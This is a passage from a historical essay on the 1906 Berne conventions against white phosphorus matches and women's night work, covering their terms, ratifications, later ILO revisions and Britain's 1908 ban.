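The second conference met at Berne from 17 to 26 September 1906. This time the delegates were diplomats and senior officials with authority to sign. Arthur Fontaine, the head of the French labour department, came with the French ambassador, and the six Swiss delegates included the president of the national association of spinners and weavers. The delegates worked from the two texts of 1905.

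Each state that ratifies the phosphorus treaty must carry out the ban even if its competitors do not. The ban does not depend on Japan or any other state joining, or on a minimum number of ratifications. The delegates had little choice if they wanted a treaty in 1906, because the acceptances required by the earlier terms had not come.

Seven states signed without the condition: Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Five had already passed their own bans, and Luxembourg had no match industry. Italy was probably the only one that had to introduce a ban because of the treaty.

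Finland did not sign the convention, though some accounts include it among the signatories. Verdragenbank's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, the Dutch government's register of the treaty, lists no Finnish signature and records that Finland acceded on 13 October 1921. In 1906 Finland was still part of the Russian Empire. The mistake is easy to make because Finland was the first country to ban white phosphorus in its factories, in 1872.

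### Who declined, and why

Thirteen states signed the night work convention on the same day. Six of them did not sign the phosphorus convention: Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Britain, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. These governments were evidently willing to make a labour treaty but objected to the phosphorus convention in particular.

Belgium explained its position most plainly, and its reasons matched the condition its match manufacturers had set in 1895, that other countries act too. The government had no such difficulty with the night work convention, which it described as much more general because it applied to all the industries that employed women. It did not insist that Japan join that convention, although Japan had factories too. Belgium probably treated the two treaties differently because it exported matches in direct competition with Japan and could lose much of that trade if a ban left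 Japan out.

Britain sent Herbert Samuel, a junior minister at the Home Office, and Malcolm Delevingne, an official from the same department. The government had instructed them not to sign. Hansard (1906) records that two members of parliament, John Ward and David Shackleton, questioned the Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, about it on 25 October. Ward had heard that the British delegates had walked out while the conference was discussing phosphorus. Gladstone denied this and said they had stayed and stated the government's views in full. Shackleton asked what those views were. Gladstone answered that the grounds were too long to give in a parliamentary reply and promised to publish papers. A memorandum on the conference followed on 4 December, according to Hansard.

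Britain's earlier policy suggests the grounds were that the tighter factory rules were working and that a ban would hurt exports to the tropics for little gain.

Sweden's refusal is harder to reconcile with its politicians' earlier statements. In 1897 the upper chamber had objected to a complete ban partly because there was no international agreement, yet Sweden did not sign the one reached in 1906. The upper chamber presumably had in mind an agreement that included Sweden's competitors. The treaty would also have ended the production for export that Sweden's 1901 law allowed.

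Austria-Hungary's match makers feared Japanese competition, so a treaty without Japan did not reassure them. Spain and Portugal also stayed out. Their reasons are less clear, and neither was a leading exporter.

Norway took part in the talks of 1905, while still in a union with Sweden, but signed neither treaty in 1906. It is sometimes counted among the states that refused, but it seems more likely that Norway was absent from Berne in 1906, because the International Labour Office wrote that it first attended a conference of this kind as an independent country in 1913.

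The exporters' refusals reinforced one another. Belgium was worried about Japan, but it also faced competition from Swedish, British and Austrian makers, whose governments were staying out as well. If those four governments had joined the treaty together, Japan would have been the only large competitor left. The treaty as signed did not allow a government to make its accession conditional on another's. Governments could have agreed privately to join on the same day, but none seems to have tried this at Berne.

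### The treaty article by article

The convention has only six articles. The UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909) prints them in the original French and in English.

Under Article 1, the states "bind themselves to prohibit" the manufacture, importation and sale of matches containing white phosphorus in their territories. This duty fell on governments and not directly on match makers, so each state without a suitable law had to pass one. The article makes no exceptions for small firms or for pastes with only a little white phosphorus, which the Belgian, Dutch and Japanese factory rules had all permitted.

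The article does not mention exports, but a country that neither makes nor imports white phosphorus matches has none to export. It also does not ban white phosphorus itself. Chemical works needed it to make the red phosphorus used in safety matches, so a ban on the element would have stopped production of those too. Member states could go further than the article required, as Denmark did by allowing only safety matches.

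Article 2 requires each state to take the administrative measures needed for "strict execution" of the treaty at home. The governments must also send one another, through ordinary diplomatic channels, their laws on the subject and their reports on how they apply them.

The treaty provides no supervision beyond these reports. It creates no office to receive them and gives no right to inspect factories in another country. It sets no penalty for a state that breaks its promise and names no court to settle disputes. Neither convention included a proposed commission to supervise labour treaties. The Belgian government told the Kamer der Volksvertegenwoordigers that the nearly identical clause in the night work convention guaranteed control while respecting national independence and sovereignty. The claim about sovereignty is more convincing than the claim about control. The night work clause at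 least calls for periodic reports, whereas the phosphorus clause does not say how often a government must report.

Weak supervision probably mattered less for matches than it would have for many other products. Makers sold matches openly and in huge numbers, so a firm that suspected a foreign rival of using white phosphorus could buy a box and have a chemist test it. The firm also had a strong commercial reason to complain to its own government. Conditions inside a foreign factory at night were much harder to check.

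Article 3 excludes colonies, possessions and protectorates unless the mother country's government gives notice to include them. This was a serious gap, because hot countries were an important market for phosphorus matches. Unless the Netherlands gave such notice, for example, the treaty left Japanese makers free to keep selling poisonous matches in the Dutch East Indies. Dutch makers could no longer make such matches at home to compete.

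Article 4 gave governments until 31 December 1908 to ratify the treaty and deposit their ratifications with the Swiss Federal Council. The Swiss would then close the official record of the deposits, and the treaty would come into force three years later. The Verdragenbank register gives the starting date as 1 January 1912 for the six signatories that ratified on time. Makers therefore had more than five years after the signing to use up their materials and learn the new process.

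Article 5 lets any other state join by writing to the Federal Council, and the ban takes effect in that country five years after the notification. This gave later members nearly the same period as the signatories, who had about five years from the day they signed. Match makers in the later members were also more likely to need the time, because they were often still using white phosphorus. Britain, which changed its mind and acceded three days before the 1908 deadline, did not have to apply the treaty until 28 December 1913, almost two years after Germany.

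Article 6 deals with denunciation, the formal act of leaving a treaty. No state could give notice until five years after the Swiss closed the record of deposits, at the end of 1913, and the notice took another year to take effect. A signatory that ratified on time was therefore bound by the ban for at least three years, from January 1912 to the end of 1914. After that it could leave at a year's notice, and its departure would not release the others. Under the night work convention, states had to wait at least twelve years before giving notice.

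Under the article, the five-year wait before a state could give notice of withdrawal ran from the closing of the record, not from the state's accession. A country that acceded in mid-1914 could therefore give notice immediately and leave by 1915, before the ban would have applied to it in mid-1919.

Even so, the rules on leaving the treaty meant that a maker deciding whether to buy new equipment could be more confident that the ban would last than under a national law. The Swiss parliament had soon repealed its first ban under pressure. Once the treaty was in force, a government under the same pressure would have had to wait, give a year's notice and explain itself to the other members.

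### What the import ban did for a maker who complied

A ban on manufacture alone would have put the makers who obeyed it at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. Suppose, using invented figures, that a case of matches costs 20 francs to make with white phosphorus and 21 francs with sesquisulphide. If a country forbids its own makers to use white phosphorus but still lets in foreign matches made with it, a foreign rival can undersell them by a franc at home, and the workers' health improves only because the work moves abroad.

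An import ban removes this advantage in the home market, since the rival must also spend 21 francs on each case he sells there. The treaty removes it in the other member countries too. The table shows how much cheaper the rival's case is in each market if his own country still allows white phosphorus.

| Where the makers compete | Ban on manufacture only | National ban that includes imports | Treaty |
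|---|---|---|---|
| The complying maker's own country | 1 franc | None | None |
| Other member countries | 1 franc | 1 franc | None |
| Countries outside the treaty | 1 franc | 1 franc | 1 franc |

The third column is based on the assumption that the other countries have no bans of their own. In 1906 most of the seven already had bans, so the treaty changed their trade with one another less than the table suggests. The main immediate change for trade was that Italy promised to close its market too. The treaty also turned separate national laws into mutual commitments, which a single parliament could no longer withdraw at short notice.

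The treaty also made smuggling harder. Article 1 required every member to stop production as well as imports, whereas an import ban alone left factories across the border free to supply smugglers with cheap matches. Switzerland had suffered from smuggling during its first ban. Three of its large neighbours, France, Germany and Italy, had now signed the treaty, which left Austria-Hungary as the only neighbouring source.

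Each country that joined the treaty closed another market to foreign matches made with white phosphorus. A Belgian firm that wanted to sell in Germany had to make a separate line without it or convert its whole factory. As member countries took a larger share of its sales, the firm saved less by keeping the old paste and had less reason to oppose a ban at home. This pressure was weak with seven members, but it would grow if a large importer or one of the main exporters joined.

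The treaty did not help complying match makers compete in countries outside it, so the exporting countries had as much reason to want Japan included after the conference as before.

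## The treaty on women's night work and its later history

Exporters had much less to fear from the night work convention, and all thirteen governments at the 1906 conference signed it: Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Some accounts give fourteen signatories because they count Austria and Hungary separately. One minister signed for both, and an official from each then added his own name.

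### Which women and which hours

The UK Treaty Series' *International Convention Respecting the Prohibition of Night Work for Women* (1910) prints the text in French and English. Article 1 prohibits industrial night work for women of any age in undertakings with more than ten workers, counting both men and women. Businesses that employ only members of the family are exempt.

Each state decided what counted as an industrial undertaking, but its definition had to include mines, quarries and manufacturing. The treaty did not cover agriculture or commerce, and each state drew the line between them and industry in its own law. In December 1906 the Labour member Arthur Henderson asked Gladstone, the Home Secretary, whether the treaty covered laundries. Gladstone answered that each state was to settle the definition (Hansard, 1906).

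The treaty required that women have at least eleven consecutive hours of rest at night, including the hours from ten in the evening to five in the morning. A woman who stopped work at ten could not start again until nine the next morning, and one who started at five had to have stopped by six the evening before. A factory could still employ women throughout the other seventeen hours of the day by using two shifts, and only a factory that ran all night had to use men for part of the time.

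The delegates easily agreed on the ban and argued mainly about how long the night's rest should be. According to the ILO's *The International Protection of Women* (1921), Germany, Austria-Hungary, Denmark, France, Luxembourg and Switzerland wanted twelve hours, as did the International Association. A twelve-hour rest would leave at most twelve hours at the factory, or ten to eleven hours of work after meal breaks. It would therefore indirectly limit the working day, which governments were not ready to do by treaty. Belgium, Sweden and Norway would accept no more than ten hours. The Italians proposed eleven, and the others accepted.

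Employers could suspend the ban after an unforeseeable stoppage that did not recur regularly, such as one caused by a flood or a broken engine. They could also suspend it when materials would otherwise spoil, so a cannery could keep women on through the night to process a catch of fish. Seasonal industries could shorten the night rest to ten hours on sixty days a year, and any other business could do the same in exceptional circumstances. States that had not yet regulated night work by adult women could begin with a ten-hour rest for up to three years.

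Most industries had two years to prepare after the Swiss closed the record of ratifications. Three industries had ten years: factories making raw sugar from beet, wool combing and spinning, and open-air mining in places where the climate stopped work for at least four months a year. The British translation mistakenly has "weaving" for the French *filature*, which means spinning.

The rules were even looser outside Europe. A government that applied the treaty to a colony could exempt kinds of "native labour" that it could not supervise. The night's rest could be shorter where the climate or the condition of the local population required it, if women had compensating rest during the day.

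### Why this treaty was easier to sign

Most of the signatories already had a similar law. Britain had kept women out of textile mills at night since 1844, Switzerland out of factories since 1877, Germany since 1891 and France since 1892. The ILO also lists Austria, Italy, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Sweden and Norway as having a ban before the conference, but notes that Italy and Belgium allowed wide exceptions.

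The treaty required no changes from some governments. In June 1905 the Home Secretary, Akers Douglas, told the Commons that he understood the proposed limits to be less strict than those already in English law (Hansard 1905). Britain's delegates had nevertheless abstained on both drafts that year, as instructed. Once the night work text was ready to sign, Britain could accept it without imposing new requirements on its own manufacturers, and the treaty might raise their competitors' standards.

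A report to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives explained that the convention set only a minimum, which several countries had already written into law, but that it went further than Belgium's act of 1889. Belgium therefore needed a new law, and Colaert (1911), in *Projet de loi sur l'interdiction du travail de nuit des femmes*, reported that the parliamentary committee supported it unanimously. Unlike the ban on white phosphorus matches, the convention did not impose its cost on a single exporting trade, and its exceptions and long delays gave the most difficult cases time to adjust.

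Denmark signed with a reservation. It could not ratify by the deadline of 31 December 1908 because its government could not put a bill on women's night work before parliament until the autumn of 1910, when it planned to revise the factory act of 1901. It said it might accede later. *Internationaal Verdrag nopens het verbod van nachtarbeid van vrouwen* (1972), in the Dutch government's treaty journal, the Tractatenblad, lists no Danish accession in the following six decades.

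Nine of the thirteen signatories ratified on time, Austria-Hungary one day before the deadline and Portugal on the last day. Italy and Sweden were late, and the governments agreed to treat the record as open until 14 January 1910. Italy joined two weeks before that date and Sweden on the day itself. The convention came into force for all eleven on 14 January 1912. Spain never ratified it. The ILO named Denmark and Luxembourg as the two signatories that had not ratified, but the Dutch register shows that Luxembourg was the second country to do so, in November 1907.

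The treaty achieved less than these figures suggest. It had nearly twice as many signatories as the phosphorus convention largely because it required less of them. In Britain, Germany, France and Switzerland, it mainly made an existing law harder to repeal, since states had to wait twelve years before they could give notice to leave.

### The proposed commission

Governments had avoided international supervision of labour law since 1890, when Switzerland proposed a permanent labour bureau at the Berlin conference. The delegates preferred a German suggestion to leave enforcement to each state and exchange information. In 1905 Switzerland proposed a body to enforce the phosphorus agreement, which won no more support than the bureau had, according to the Government Printing Office's *Report on International Action and Machinery Regulating Labor* (1919), a confidential paper written for American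 officials before the peace conference.

At the 1906 conference Britain proposed a permanent commission to observe and report on how governments enforced the treaties. This was the strongest supervision plan proposed at Berne, although Britain was refusing to sign the phosphorus convention. Britain probably had little to fear from inspection of its night work law, which was stricter than the treaty and was enforced by a factory inspectorate. It had more to gain from a check on countries where the law was new or inspectors were few.

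France and Switzerland proposed a milder plan for a commission that would only give advice, and only when a state asked for it. Ten delegations, including the British, signed a resolution supporting this plan. Each state would send a delegate. The commission would meet at most once a year unless its members agreed otherwise, in each European capital in alphabetical order. It would consider doubtful points in the convention, and could also advise on the terms for countries outside Europe and prepare for new conferences. The resolution expressly barred it from making inquiries or interfering in any state's administration.

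Germany, Austria, Hungary and Belgium did not sign even this. Their reasons are not certain, but Germany's position was consistent with the one it had taken in Berlin sixteen years earlier, and Belgium considered an exchange of reports sufficient.

The resolution would become binding only when every signatory of the convention accepted it, and the Swiss government agreed to keep negotiating with the four. This requirement gave each of the four a veto, as the 1905 phosphorus draft had given Japan. The four did not change their position, and the commission was never created. That left only the duty in Article 5 to exchange laws and periodic reports through diplomatic channels. When minor questions about the treaties came up later, the Swiss Federal Council acted as intermediary.

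### The dispute over protecting women only

Many campaigners for the ban were feminists, socialists or trade unionists. EBSCO's *Bern Convention Prohibits Night Work for Women* summarises their argument that women who worked at night still had to look after children and a household by day, so they slept too little, and their health and families suffered. The International Association's office studied the effects of night work on women's health for several years before it asked for a treaty.

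In Britain the leaders of the women's unions agreed. Wikander (2017), a historian at Stockholm University, describes how Margaret Bondfield and Mary Macarthur supported special laws for women as well as other efforts to improve their working conditions. Sophy Sanger, who went with them to Paris in 1919 to influence the new labour organisation, had helped to found the Association's British section. Few women then had a union strong enough to bargain for protection, but union leaders like these could get a protective law at once. Some reformers also hoped that factories unable to employ women at night would find it simpler to close at night, which would help the men too.

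Other women organised against the ban. Wikander (2017), in *Copenhagen Stockholm Brussels*, found them in both the socialist and the middle-class women's movements. They objected that a law for women only reserved night work, and any higher pay that went with it, for men. An employer who needed someone able to work any shift would hire a man. The ban was a particular problem for women who set type for newspapers, because printers prepared the morning papers at night.

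The objection reached an official conference in 1913, when the Swiss government invited experts to Berne to discuss a ten-hour day for women and a ban on night work by young people. The Norwegian delegate said that many people in his country opposed all special protection for women, and he demanded the same law for both sexes. The ILO wrote that until then nobody had questioned whether special protection was desirable. People in the women's movement already had, though the ILO's claim may be true of the conferences, where almost everyone was a man.

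In March 1919 the commission drafting the labour clauses of the peace treaty heard several women's organisations. A memorandum presented by the French campaigner Gabrielle Duchêne made the fullest case against women-only laws. It argued that these laws usually barred women from certain industries but left them free to do other work just as bad for their health. It asked for the same rules for all adult workers, and for restrictions on particular processes instead of bans on whole industries. It also proposed that, before any such restriction, a committee including women workers, inspectors and doctors should find out whether the employer could remove the danger, since doing so would benefit men as well.

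The match trade illustrates her point. In 1906 a woman in a British match factory could not work at night, but she could still pack white phosphorus matches all day. Removing white phosphorus protected both men and women, and no woman lost her job to a man because of it.

Some women who spoke in 1919 did not go as far as Duchêne. The International Women's Council also wanted equal treatment, but it called night work harmful to family life and asked for its abolition where this would not put women at a disadvantage. In Washington that autumn, the First International Congress of Working Women asked every country to adopt the Berne convention and to prohibit night work for men too as far as possible. The ILO's conclusion in 1921 that women "no longer ask for privileges" was too simple, because organised working women had asked in 1919 for the night work ban to cover more countries.

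Much of the disagreement was over whether a ban for women would lead to a ban for everyone. If it would, it was worth having despite some harm to women who wanted night shifts. If men kept working nights, the ban only divided the jobs by sex. Over the following decades industry used more night work, and the general ban that the reformers hoped for did not come. The medical argument also weakened, because lack of sleep harms men too, and the extra strain on women came mainly from housework, which the treaty did nothing to share out.

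It is hard to say how many women lost work because of the treaty. Probably only a few thousand women in western Europe worked at night, so the immediate loss cannot have been large. Older national bans make it hard to isolate the treaty's effect on employment or hours. A count of women on night shifts also leaves out those whom an employer never hired because he wanted workers he could move between shifts. The objectors worried chiefly about these women, and the treaty's reporting clause did not require governments to look for them.

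### The ILO conventions of 1919, 1934 and 1948

During the First World War several countries stopped applying the Berne convention. At the ILO's first conference, held in Washington in October and November 1919, delegates agreed to restore the ban on women's night work and extend it. The new convention also covered factories with ten or fewer workers, which the Berne convention had exempted. It still required eleven consecutive hours of rest at night, including the hours from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

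Italy, which had proposed the eleven-hour compromise at Berne, now wanted twelve hours, and Norway supported it. Most delegates saw no need, because a long night had been a way to shorten the working day, and the conference was now limiting the day directly to eight hours for both men and women. The Berne convention had left each state to define much of what counted as industry, but the ILO's *Night Work (Women) Convention, 1919* named particular kinds of work to which the ban applied, including the building of tunnels, bridges and sewers. By October 1921 Britain, Greece, India, Romania and Czechoslovakia had ratified the new convention.

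The convention required the ILO's governing body to report on how it was working at least once every ten years, which gave governments a regular chance to ask for changes. Sweden, Britain and Belgium proposed revisions before the first report. In February 1931 Bondfield, by then Minister of Labour, told the Commons that two changes were under discussion: exempting women in supervisory posts, and letting governments move the banned hours to between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Her own government had proposed the exemption for supervisors (Hansard, 1931). Bondfield had supported special laws for women in 1919, but she now accepted that the rule covered some women who did not need it.

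The 1931 conference narrowly failed to adopt the revision, as the ILO's *Partial Revision of the Convention Concerning Employment of Women During the Night* (1934) recounts. Governments then asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court at The Hague, whether the 1919 text covered women who managed others and did no manual work. In November 1932 the court said by six votes to five that it did. The convention, which was meant for mill hands, therefore stopped a woman engineer from supervising a power station at night. In February 1933 the British Minister of Labour, Sir Henry Betterton, told the Commons that the ILO had to decide what to do about the opinion (Hansard (1933)).

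The ILO settled the matter with its *Night Work (Women) Convention (Revised), 1934* (1934), which exempted women in responsible management posts who did not ordinarily do manual work. The convention also let a government choose the interval from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. for a particular industry or area, but only in exceptional circumstances and after consulting employers and workers.

A further revision in 1948 gave employers more flexibility in scheduling shifts. It kept the eleven hours of rest but, according to the copy in the National Library of New Zealand, required only seven consecutive hours of it to fall between ten at night and seven in the morning. National authorities could set different hours for different areas and industries. A factory could now run a women's shift until midnight, or start one at five in the morning, as long as it left seven consecutive hours clear. This made it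 easier to run two eight-hour shifts a day, which had been awkward when work had to stop at ten.

The Netherlands ratified the Berne convention in 1908 and later all three ILO conventions on women's night work. It denounced the 1919 convention in 1937 and the 1934 convention in 1954, each time because a newer version had replaced it. In February 1972 it denounced the 1948 convention without replacing it. Britain had left the Berne convention in January 1937 and Sweden in November 1949, and Switzerland gave notice in January 1972. The early departures look like formalities for governments that were moving to newer texts, but those of the 1970s were part of a retreat from the ban.

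### The 1990 instruments and the Stoeckel ruling

By 1990 the ILO's members no longer agreed on whether night work was a women's question, and that June the organisation adopted two instruments. A protocol to the 1948 convention kept the ban but let governments relax it for a branch of industry or an occupation, usually with the agreement of employers and unions. Governments could not relax it for women around the time of childbirth. The new Night Work Convention applied to men and women alike. It allowed night work but required health checks, transfers to day work for people who became unfit for nights, and alternatives to night work for women before and after childbirth. Its terms were close to what Duchêne had asked for in 1919.

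A criminal case in eastern France then made the old ban untenable in most of western Europe. Alfred Stoeckel managed the company Suma, which planned to dismiss about 200 people because of foreign competition. To save some of the jobs, the company agreed with the unions to introduce continuous shifts, and a majority of the women voted to work nights. French law still banned night work for women, and the authorities prosecuted Stoeckel for employing 77 women at night.

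The European Court of Justice ruled on 25 July 1991 that a member state could not prohibit night work by women if it allowed men to do it. The European Community's equal treatment directive of 1976 permitted special protection for pregnancy and motherhood, but the court found that the risks of night work were otherwise much the same for both sexes. It said employers could deal with any greater danger of assault on women at night without excluding them. The court also did not accept women's family responsibilities as a justification, because the directive was not meant to settle how couples divided the work at home. The ruling thus rejected both of the reformers' main arguments from 1906.

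Governments now had conflicting obligations, because the 1948 convention required a ban that European law forbade. They could leave the convention only during one year in every ten, and the current one-year period ended in February 1992. France, Belgium, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain gave notice of withdrawal that month. In 1993 the European Court added that a national court might still have to apply a ban if a treaty older than the Community bound its country to states outside the Community. France did not remove the prohibition from its labour code until 2001.

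Other countries left the older conventions in the same years. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning employment of women during the night* lists denunciations of the 1919 convention by Argentina in March 1992 and Austria in July 2001. But many states outside Europe stayed. In April 2011 the 1948 convention still had 46 ratifications in effect, the 1919 convention 27, and the 1934 convention 15.

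| Instrument | In force from | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Berne convention, 1906 | January 1912 | No recorded end date, though several parties have left |
| ILO convention, 1919 | June 1921 | Abrogated by the ILO in 2017 |
| ILO convention, 1934 | November 1936 | Abrogated by the ILO in 2017 |
| ILO convention, 1948 | February 1951 | Binds the states that have not denounced it |
| Protocol to the 1948 convention, 1990 | June 1990 | Binds the states that have ratified it |
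| Night Work Convention, 1990 | January 1995 | Binds the states that have ratified it; covers both sexes |

The Berne convention has no clause that ends it when its members adopt a newer treaty, so each state has to denounce it separately. It ceased to bind the Netherlands on 10 May 1974, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention respecting the prohibition of night work for women in industrial employment* gives no date on which it ended for all parties. France, Germany, Belgium and Italy had not denounced it by 1972. Unless they have done so since, they are still formally parties to a ban that European law does not allow them to enforce.

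## Ratification and Britain's change of course, 1906 to 1912

Six of the seven governments that signed the phosphorus convention ratified it before the deadline at the end of 1908. The Verdragenbank register lists the ratification dates.

| State | Ratified | Bound from |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 12 November 1907 | 1 January 1912 |
| Switzerland | 10 January 1908 | 1 January 1912 |
| Denmark | 4 March 1908 | 1 January 1912 |
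| Germany | 12 June 1908 | 1 January 1912 |
| Netherlands | 8 September 1908 | 1 January 1912 |
| France | 23 December 1908 | 1 January 1912 |
| Italy | 6 July 1910 | 6 July 1915 |

Luxembourg, which had no match makers to oppose the ban, ratified first. France did not ratify until eight days before the deadline, although its state factories had given up white phosphorus about ten years earlier. Italy ratified eighteen months after the deadline, and its obligations began exactly five years after that, the same delay that Article 5 gave to states joining later.

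The convention came into force on 1 January 1912. It probably had no immediate effect in the six countries it bound, because those that made matches had already banned white phosphorus matches. France also applied it to Réunion, New Caledonia and French Polynesia. Britain had refused to sign in 1906, but its factories had stopped using white phosphorus two years before the convention came into force.

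### The British government refuses again

In October 1906 Gladstone, the Home Secretary, promised the Commons papers that included a memorandum by Herbert Samuel, who had represented Britain at Berne. Lord Lytton went through the memorandum's arguments in the House of Lords on 25 April 1907 (Hansard, 1907). He wanted Britain to join the convention, so his account of the memorandum was not neutral.

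According to Lytton, Britain was willing to sign if every other country that exported matches did the same. He pointed out that these included the United States, whose constitution did not let the federal government make such an agreement for the states. The offer therefore committed Britain to very little. The memorandum also relied on Britain's strict factory rules and warned that a ban would make more work for customs officers, might raise the price of matches and would delay other reforms. Lytton thought some of these objections far-fetched. Lord Beauchamp replied for the government that it stood by the memorandum.

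### Five cases at one factory

Lytton had raised the subject because a worker at Moreland and Sons' match factory in Gloucester had died of phosphorus necrosis that January. The factory had already had three cases in 1905, under special rules that the Home Office introduced in 1900.

The first case was a man who had worked for six or seven years at a dipping machine in a well-ventilated room. In Hansard's *Outbreak of necrosis at Messrs Morelands*, the Home Secretary, Akers Douglas, said that the man chewed tobacco at work and had lost a tooth after a blow to the jaw. By June there had been two more cases, according to Hansard (1905). One was a woman who packed dry matches. She had a tooth out and went straight back to work without the certificate of fitness that the rules required. The other had suffered from phosphorus poisoning years before and had since moved to other work, most recently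 as a night watchman.

The man who died in 1907, Thomas Davis, had lost a leg, worked sitting down and chewed tobacco. Gladstone sent the chief inspector of factories, Whitelegge, and a senior Home Office official, Cunynghame, to Gloucester. Gladstone reported in Hansard's *Death from phosphorus poisoning* that they had found no breach of the rules.

Their report recommended gloves, a redesigned fork for picking up matches, a ban on chewing tobacco, and employing only adult men at the dipping tables. They also conceded that little more could be done without banning white phosphorus matches or mechanising the work. This summary comes from *White phosphorus misadventures #15 Phosphorus Tom’s Lethal tobacco*, a page on What Lies Beneath Rattlechain Lagoon, a campaign website very hostile to the phosphorus industry. It is broadly consistent with Lytton's remark that the report led him to expect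 more cases.

Beauchamp argued that the death did not count against the rules because Davis had spent twelve years in an Irish match factory before 1900 and had almost certainly contracted the disease there. The disease could indeed appear long after exposure. In May 1904 a woman who had worked for Bryant and May for 34 years died of necrosis, about three years after the firm gave up white phosphorus, and Hansard (1904) records that the inquest could not establish when she had contracted it. But if the disease could stay hidden for seven years or more, the low number of cases since 1900 was weak evidence that the new rules worked, which Beauchamp ignored when he praised them.

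Another case followed in 1908. That December, Gladstone told the Commons that ten British firms still used white phosphorus, and that one of them had had five cases in five years and the others none. Hansard (1908) does not name the firm, but the earlier cases identify it as Moreland's. Lord Ronaldshay, a Conservative member, concluded that the firm or its inspectors must have been negligent. But the 1907 visit had found no negligence, and one case a year is too few to show why Moreland's had more cases than the other firms.

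### What the match makers wanted in return

Gladstone explained the change of policy in the final Commons debate, recorded in Hansard as *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill*. After the Berne conference, the Home Office had begun drafting stricter factory rules. It found they would impose a serious cost on the trade, so it dropped them and decided a ban would be simpler.

The makers had fought the Home Office over rules before. British Online Archives' *Aftermath*, a catalogue of Bryant and May's papers, lists the minutes of a 1900 arbitration between several match companies and the factory inspectorate. With still tighter rules expected, the makers had less to gain from keeping the old paste. Belgian makers had accepted a ban in the 1890s for the same reason.

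They had not agreed by 9 March 1908, when Gladstone said he was in touch with them but did not think they were ready to give up white phosphorus. He also confirmed that Norway, like Sweden, banned white phosphorus matches only at home and let its factories export them to Britain. Stanley Wilson, a Yorkshire member, asked whether Gladstone would consider a tariff on foreign matches, but got no answer (Hansard, 1908).

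Gladstone introduced a bill on 30 July, with Samuel as its supporter. In December, Beauchamp told the Lords that all the match manufacturers in the United Kingdom would accept a ban if Parliament also prohibited imports of white phosphorus matches. His figures show how much foreign competition the import ban would remove. Britain had imported about 10 million gross of boxes in 1907, of which 6 million were safety matches. He said that most of the other 4 million gross (576 million boxes) probably contained white phosphorus (Hansard, 1908).

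A ban on white phosphorus matches thus protected British makers from some foreign rivals without a tariff. Akers Douglas, now in opposition, approved of this effect of the bill and added that some members might want to take the policy much further.

Seven principal firms had formed a British Match Makers Association in 1905, according to the *Chronology of the global match industry*. This probably made it easier for the Home Office to reach an agreement with the whole trade. It also made some MPs suspicious. Ronaldshay feared that the makers would form a trust and raise prices once the foreign matches were gone.

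### Why Britain moved in 1908

Lehmann (2017), in *Match-making in Britain from 1827 to 1910*, argues that neither the government nor the industry was prepared to accept a ban until a chemical alternative existed. The existence of a substitute explains why a ban was practicable. But Bryant and May had stopped using white phosphorus by 1901, so it does not explain why Britain took until 1908 to adopt one.

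The new cases do not explain the timing either. Gladstone said in 1908 that even a single recent case would have justified the bill, yet the government had restated its refusal three months after Davis died. Labour members, many of them trade unionists, had pressed for a ban since 1906 and supported the bill. Their pressure and the cases at Moreland's kept the Home Office working on the problem and made stricter rules likely, which gave the makers a reason to negotiate.

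Foreign bans seem to have mattered least. Britain's condition of 1906, that all the exporting countries should join, was no closer to being met. Belgium, Sweden, Austria-Hungary, Japan and the United States were still outside the convention when Britain joined it. In the final debate, Akers Douglas asked what Japan and the United States intended to do, because their decisions would affect British manufacturers, but nobody answered him.

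The makers had evidently stopped treating exports as the deciding question. One likely reason is that sesquisulphide matches had by then proved satisfactory in hot climates. Another is that the makers could now expect a larger share of the home market, which might make up for any sales lost abroad to cheaper matches. Their consent, on terms the Home Office could meet, best explains the timing.

In 1909, World Socialism's *Points from the Factory Inspector's Report* took a more cynical view, describing the ban as reform at almost no cost because better and cheaper matches had nearly driven out the poisonous kind. It contrasted this with lead poisoning, which had risen from 578 cases to 646 in a year without any proposal to ban lead from the potteries. The claim about matches was exaggerated, since ten firms still used white phosphorus and imports were large. But the comparison with lead is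 fair, because Parliament banned a poison that its users had agreed to give up and that harmed far fewer workers than lead did.

### The Act of 1908

The bill passed its second reading in the Commons without opposition in October, received royal assent on 21 December 1908 and became law throughout the United Kingdom. Britain acceded to the convention a week later. The *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act 1908* (1908), as published in the Irish Statute Book, has five sections.

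Section 1 banned the use of white phosphorus in making matches. A factory that broke the ban was treated as breaking the Factory and Workshop Act of 1901, so the existing inspectors could enforce it. Inspectors could take samples of any material in use, and an employer who refused was guilty of obstructing them. The employer could require the inspector to divide the sample and leave him a sealed part, so that he could arrange his own test.

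Section 2 banned selling white phosphorus matches or keeping them for sale. A court could order the seller to forfeit the matches and have them destroyed, but the section set no fine. Section 3 added the matches to the list of prohibited imports. Section 4 dealt with patents. Section 5 set the starting date as 1 January 1910 and stated that white phosphorus included the substance known as yellow phosphorus.

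Retailers had an extra year, until 1 January 1911, to sell their stock. Ronaldshay tried to get them another year. He explained that small grocers had to order about ten gross of boxes to have their own names printed on the wrappers, and he cited a grocer in Peterborough who needed three years to sell his stock. Other members laughed this off, and one of them, Seddon, said he had spent twenty years in the grocery trade. The House rejected the amendment.

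British makers therefore had just over a year between the Act's passing and the ban. The convention would have let them continue until 28 December 1913, so Parliament gave up almost four years of the delay that Article 5 allowed. This suggests that changing the process was not difficult by then, at least for firms that could get a licence.

### The patent clause

Like Wood in 1902, Gladstone saw that a ban could favour the firms that held patents on the substitute. He told the Commons that the government could not prohibit imports if doing so would favour two or three manufacturers at the expense of the rest.

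He did not name the patent holders, but they almost certainly included Bryant and May, Diamond or both, because the two firms had reportedly acquired the British rights to the Sévène and Cahen process.

The holders agreed to let other makers use their existing patents for what Gladstone called "a nominal figure", in recognition of their rights. They also promised to license future processes at a near-nominal price. Neither Gladstone nor Beauchamp said what the figure was. British patents then lasted fourteen years, so rights dating from the late 1890s had only a few years left, which made the concession smaller.

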